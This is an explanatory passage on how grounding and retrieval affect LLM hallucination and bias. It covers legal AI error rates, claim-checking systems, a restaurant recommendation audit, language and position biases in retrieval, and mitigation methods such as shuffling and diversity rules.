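Commercial legal tools were an early test of whether grounding answers in professional sources would solve the problem of hallucination. In 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues published an assessment of leading AI tools for legal research. *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026) reports that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These figures describe products from before the publication date, not the ones lawyers use now.

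*HalluHard* took 200 of its 250 legal questions from that study, but the two studies' error rates aren't comparable, so they don't show that nothing has improved. The older figure is a share of answers, while the 33% to 36% for models with search is a share of individual claims. If 33% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, 86% of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the actual share would be lower. Fan and colleagues also tested general chatbots with web search, follow-up questions and compulsory citations, not tools with access to a legal database.

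Tests of legal work have since become stricter about such errors. Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey currently run a test in which agents carry out 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges checks every document they produce against the source files. Work that meets all the other criteria but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This scoring is closer than an average over claims to how a court would treat a brief with one invented case.

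### Checking an answer claim by claim

A checking system can detect many of these errors after the model writes its answer. Suppose a chatbot writes that Trattoria Bellanova "opened in 1974 and was the first Italian restaurant in the North End". The system splits this into two claims and compares each with the cited passage. The passage supports only the year, so the system can look for another source for the second claim, rewrite it or delete it.

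The checker that Fan and colleagues built for their test works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts separate claims from the answer, along with the source cited for each.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times, and stops when it has enough.
3. The software opens the most promising pages and PDF files and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. A language model judges whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim.

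An older method called SAFE checks claims against only the short excerpts that a search engine displays. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table that the excerpts omit, or accept a false one because an excerpt is ambiguous.

To measure accuracy, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. This table shows how often the verdicts agreed:

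| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The new checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the methods are good at telling whether a reference is correct, but they are less reliable at telling whether it supports the claim. References that don't support the claim are the more common problem. The sample is small, so the gap between 87.9% and 84.9% amounts to about four claims. The new checker's clearest advantage over the OpenAI model is that it costs about a third as much.

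The value of 88% agreement depends on how common errors are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 claims are unsupported and the checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It flags about nine of the 10 unsupported claims and about 11 of the 90 supported ones. If the system deletes every flagged claim, the share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to about 1.5%. But more than half of the deleted claims were supported, which is a good reason to look for better evidence before deleting.

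In the same example, a checker that approved every claim would agree with people 90% of the time, more often than the useful one, and catch nothing. Researchers therefore often correct for chance with a measure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The checker that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and the useful one has a kappa of about 0.53. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 comparison of 21 model judges in which raw agreement overstated the agreement beyond chance. The judges' ranking also changed between benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that the best judge of news summaries is also the best judge of medical advice.

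A model used as a judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, especially if both come from the same company or learned from similar text. Using a different company's model should help, since Tan and colleagues found that two models seldom repeated the same consistent error. It wouldn't help when the source itself is false, because even an accurate judge will find that the source supports the claim.

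People can catch some of what the software misses, but they are slow. The two students took about ten hours to check ten answers because they had to understand the papers first. That is far too long for a restaurant recommendation, but it may be reasonable for a court filing or a drug dose.

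## What grounding does and does not do about bias

Checking each claim in an answer against its source can't show whether the selection is skewed. A chatbot that recommends the same ten real restaurants in Boston to everybody would pass this check. Chen and colleagues designed their restaurant audit to separate skewed selection from hallucination by asking models for recommendations with and without a list of real restaurants.

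### The restaurant audit

Under Chen and colleagues' epistemic failure hypothesis, a model overlooks a restaurant because it never learned that the restaurant exists, so supplying a list of real places would solve the problem. Under their allocative failure hypothesis, the model prefers some places to others even when it has the full list, so solving the problem requires changing how the model chooses.

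The researchers tested two OpenAI models, two Google models and one from Meta on 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. For each neighbourhood, they asked every model to recommend ten restaurants to each of 320 invented users, one for every combination of five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of visitor, from local resident to tourist. They made these 486,400 requests twice, once without a list and once with 100 real places to choose from.

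| Average across models | No list | List of 100 real places |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested names that match no real place | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| Real places that the model never suggested to any user | 94.2% | 41.5% |

(An earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, covered three models, and there Chen and colleagues put the last figure at 47.5%.)

The drop in invented names fits the epistemic hypothesis, while the 41.5% supports the allocative one.

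The fall from 94.2% to 41.5% overstates how much the list helped, because the first figure is a share of all food places within five kilometres and the second is a share of only the 100 places listed. If a neighbourhood had 2,000 places (an illustrative figure), a model without a list would name about 116 of them and a model with the list about 59. No user would hear of the 1,900 places that the random draw left out. An operator could avoid this by drawing a new list for every request.

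The 31.1% is a share of distinct names, so an invented name that came up once counts as much as a real one that came up 320 times. A real restaurant also counts as invented if it was missing from the researchers' database or was more than about ten kilometres away. When the researchers added Yelp listings from 2026, the neighbourhood rates correlated at 0.986 with the original ones. The differences between neighbourhoods therefore seem reliable, but a correlation can't show that the overall rate stayed the same.

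Newer models did somewhat better without a list. Between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna, the share of invented names fell from 35.2% to 24.3%, and the share of places never suggested fell from 97.7% to 91.1%. Google's models improved by similar amounts.

When GPT-6 Luna used web search without a list, it invented places significantly less often in only two of the five cities. In three cities, it left out significantly more real places than it did without search. A likely reason is that a search for good restaurants mostly finds articles about places that are already well known.

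### Chance, taste and the order of the list

A model that picks 10 places out of 100 has to leave out 90 each time, so a high share of neglected places might seem unavoidable. But over 320 requests, the chance that random selection would never pick a particular place is

0.9^320 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

Random selection would therefore leave out practically nothing, and each place would get about 32 recommendations. Chance can't explain the 41.5%.

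Random selection is a strange standard for recommendations, though. A model that gave every user the same ten top-ranked restaurants would never suggest the other 90% of the list. The audited models fall between random selection and that fixed list, partly because they adapt their answers to the user. If they treated rich and poor users identically, they would probably leave out more restaurants.

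Some of the neglect may also be sensible, because the prompt asked for restaurants, while the lists came from a database of food places that includes coffee shops and fast-food chains. Few people who ask for a restaurant recommendation are looking for a place like Dunkin'.

The order of the list is another possible cause. Every user in a neighbourhood got the same 100 places, and the paper describes no reshuffling between requests. If a model pays less attention to some parts of a long list, the places there are at a disadvantage for all 320 users. All five models overlooked the same 18.8% of places, about nine times the 2.0% that the researchers would expect if the models chose independently. They attribute the overlap to the online material that all the models learn from, which is plausible, but a shared list order could also explain some of it.

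The researchers drew the lists at random, so list order can't explain which kinds of places the models recommended more often. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's number of Yelp reviews raised its odds of being recommended by 39%, while the same increase in its Yelp rating raised them by only 2%. The models seem to respond much more to how often people write about a place than to how much they like it. Still, the five characteristics in this analysis, which also included visits and prices, explain only a small part of what the models chose.

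### Differences between neighbourhoods and users

Without a list, models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visits to food places, fewer reviews and fewer graduates. This fits the idea that models invent names where they have little training data. But with other factors held equal, they also invented more in richer neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent areas have more small, private places that residents know but seldom write about, but they did not test this.

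"Other things equal" matters here because income and education usually rise together. According to the published coefficients, a neighbourhood one standard deviation above average in both income and graduates would have slightly fewer inventions than average, so the result doesn't mean that models generally invent more in prosperous, well-educated areas. The share of real places that the models never suggested had no significant link to income, with or without a list.

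The clearest economic differences were between users. Choosing from the same 100 places, models gave users with household incomes above $200,000 suggestions with an average bill 117% higher than those they gave users with incomes under $25,000. The places suggested to the richest users also had 37% fewer visits. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than locals with the same income.

This may be useful personalisation, since richer people can afford more. To test that, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and gave every user the same budget, between $35 and $45 a person depending on the city. Eight of the 13 previously significant differences between groups remained. The richest users still got places where the average bill was $13.30 higher than at those the poorest users got, and users over 80 got places $12.10 more expensive than minors did.

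Chen and colleagues see these remaining differences as evidence of bias, because the models act on expectations about what a group likes. That seems right for a user who has stated a budget and gets a different answer because of income. But income can predict taste as well as spending power, and the study didn't measure whether users would have liked the suggestions. The retest also covered only one model, which is now old.

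The researchers then estimated what would happen if 10% of visits followed the models' advice. Independent restaurants would gain about $14,300 a year each, and a typical McDonald's would lose about $42,400. This is the opposite of the preference for chains that other studies report. However, the estimate gives all 320 invented users equal weight. A fifth of them have incomes above $200,000 and a quarter are tourists, regardless of the neighbourhood. These users get the most expensive suggestions, so the estimate probably exaggerates the shift away from fast food.

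### How retrieval adds its own skew

Unlike the audit, a real retrieval system has to search for its candidates, and the search can favour some sources before any reach the model.

The search can only find what somebody has written and indexed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, examined why translating questions into English often improves retrieval. In a standard multilingual test, English Wikipedia covered the answers to 73% of the questions, and each of six other languages covered at most 1.4%. After adjusting for this and similar imbalances, they conclude that search models mainly favour documents in the language of the question, but their figures support this for only four of eight languages. For questions in French, Italian and Spanish, the models still slightly favoured English documents.

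Language also affects which search results the model cites. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by giving them an English question and several sources, and translating only the source they should cite. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right source 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. Some of this drop could come from poor translation or weak comprehension rather than a preference for English. But models also sometimes cited English sources that were irrelevant to the question, which is harder to explain that way. A Boston restaurant with excellent reviews in Vietnamese could therefore be at a disadvantage in both the search and the answer.

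Some search models also prefer text written by language models. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search models on collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five that were trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the machine-written version on all 14 datasets. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

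Huang and colleagues think the training examples cause the preference for machine-written text. The passages people had marked as relevant tended to be more fluent than the rest. Machine-written text also tends to be more fluent, so a search model can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. When they trained three of the neutral search models on such examples, all three shifted towards machine-written text. Fluency can't fully explain the preference, because its correlation with the search scores was very weak, at about 0.03 or less. Whatever the cause, a restaurant that has a chatbot write its web page may rank above one whose owner writes it, even without the tricks that marketers use.

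The researchers also found a way to reduce this preference without retraining. Let n be the average direction in which the embeddings of machine-written passages differ from those of the human originals, scaled to length 1. The system removes this direction from every passage embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

This reduced the average preference to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the search model. It takes only one small calculation per passage.

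### Position matters more for choices than for facts

The system has to put the retrieved passages in some order, and older models tended to miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. Large models mostly no longer have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one passage with the answer at five different positions among 20 documents. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for a small Qwen model.

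Position has a much larger effect when several options are acceptable and the model has to pick one. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models buy one of eight products in a grid of two rows and four columns. They shuffled the products and varied prices and ratings at random, then estimated how much each position added to a product's appeal, u. The chance of choosing the product in position i is

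P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j)

For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 and the first column 1.122, so u is 2.167 in the top left corner. The published estimates imply these chances when all eight products are otherwise identical:

| Model | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second) | 3% (bottom row, first) |
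| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| No position effect | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. Strong position effects also remained when the models got a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page. These models are from 2025, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact pattern won't hold for current models.

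A preference for the first items can be reasonable if the order means something. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the researchers stated in the prompt that the documents were ranked, and all the models relied more on the first ones. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the models relied on them evenly. But a model that relies on the ranking also passes on any skew from the search engine.

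### Whether RAG raises or lowers bias

Recent experiments have found that grounding can reduce or increase bias, and the retrieved documents explain much of the difference. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions with two acceptable answers. Some questions offered a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement, while others offered a man and a woman from the same profession, such as the philosophers Plato and Susanne Langer. The collection of political documents was balanced, but the collection of biographies had far more men than women.

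Their bias score counts a refusal as neutral, which makes a model that refuses most questions look fair. The table converts the scores to shares of the questions that each model actually answered:

| Model | Chose the left-leaning statement, no retrieval | With five passages | Chose the man, no retrieval | With five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | 71% | 63% | 74% |
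| Mistral 7B | 83% | 69% | refused all | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 60% | 100% (7 answers) | 95% |

Balanced documents brought all four models closer to an even political split. The skewed biographies made Llama and Qwen choose men more often, and Mistral, which had previously refused every question, mostly chose men. The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so in a sense they were following instructions. Retrieval replaced part of each model's prior with the balance of the collection, which reduces bias only if the collection is less biased than the prior.

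Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, tested a wider range of stereotypes, using general text from Wikipedia and the web. With retrieval, the overall bias score of Llama 3 8B fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. Bias decreased in nine of ten categories, including race, gender and religion, but socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to 2.58 with Wikipedia and 2.48 with web text. Each experiment ran only once, so this rise could be due to chance, though it appeared with both collections.

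The benefit disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. Reasoning alone hardly changed the overall score, which was 2.77, but reasoning combined with retrieval raised it to between 3.4 and 3.5. Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing out reasons leads the model to justify stereotypes explicitly. That doesn't explain why reasoning without retrieval did so little harm. Many current chatbots both search and reason, so the test is worth repeating on them.

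### Shuffling the candidates

Shuffling the list for every request prevents any restaurant from always having the worst position. Shuffling takes almost no computation, but a single answer still depends on the random order of its list. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested two ways to reduce this dependence. A system can rank three shuffled lists and combine the results, or it can pick one item at a time and reshuffle the rest after each pick.

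The table shows results for a small Llama model ranking 25 films. Agreement compares the rankings from 20 different starting orders, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Method | Passes through the model | Agreement | Ranking quality (nDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.64 | 23.0 |
| Three shuffled rankings combined | 3 | 0.75 | 22.6 |
| One pick at a time, with reshuffling | 25 | 0.83 | 23.2 |

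Both methods made the rankings more consistent with little effect on quality. Giving items at different positions a more equal chance of ranking highly isn't enough to make rankings consistent. A third method did this for the top five, but agreement among its rankings was only 0.12.

Shuffling removes only the effect of order. When Allouah and colleagues shuffled eight staplers, the three models in their study still never chose two of the brands. Combining several rankings could exclude such items more completely, because an item the models rank low would no longer benefit from an occasional favorable position.

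### Hiding names and reserving places

If a model favours famous restaurants, the system can hide the names. It gives the model numbered entries with cuisine, price, distance and rating, and adds the names after the model has chosen. The model then can't use anything it associates with a name, including useful knowledge that the entries leave out. In the name-swapping test on countries and companies, hiding names didn't significantly change accuracy overall. The restaurant audit didn't test this remedy. Hiding names also can't remove a skew that comes from the entries themselves. If they include the number of reviews, the model can still favour popular places.

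A diversity rule changes the selection directly. Zhao and colleagues built one for retrieved passages. They first measured how strongly each position in the prompt influences the model's answers, then ranked passages by an adjusted score:

adjusted score = relevance − μ × w × a

For the biographies, a is 1 for a passage about a man and −1 for one about a woman, w is the influence of the position, and μ sets the strength of the correction. With five passages, the correction reduced the share of men in Llama's answers from 83% to about 57%, and in Qwen's from 74% to about 55%. Relevance fell by about 1% of the range between the most and least relevant candidates for Llama, and by about 5% for Qwen. The rule worked less well for Gemma. Using it also requires someone to label every passage by group and decide what balance is right.

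For restaurants, an operator could reserve one of the ten recommendations for a place drawn at random from the list. The chance that a given place never gets this spot in 320 requests is 0.99^320, or about 4%, so the share of places that a model never suggests would fall from 41.5% to about 1.7%. To limit bad suggestions, the operator could restrict the draw to places that fit the request and have decent ratings.

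This calculation also shows a weakness in the audit's measure. A neglected restaurant would get about three of the 3,200 recommendations, enough to stop counting as invisible but too few to matter much to its owner. An operator who wants fair exposure should therefore check how many recommendations each restaurant gets, not only whether it gets any.

### Swapping the user's attributes

The name-swapping method also works for users, if the operator changes only the stated income and keeps the request and the list the same. Testing all five income levels takes five requests per neighbourhood, compared with 320 to cover every combination in the audit. The list order should stay the same within each comparison, so that it can't cause the difference, but vary between comparisons.

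Such a test only detects a difference. If the operator finds one it can't justify, the simplest remedy is to remove the attribute from the prompt and let users state what they want. The budget experiment suggests that adding a stated preference while leaving income in the prompt is not enough.
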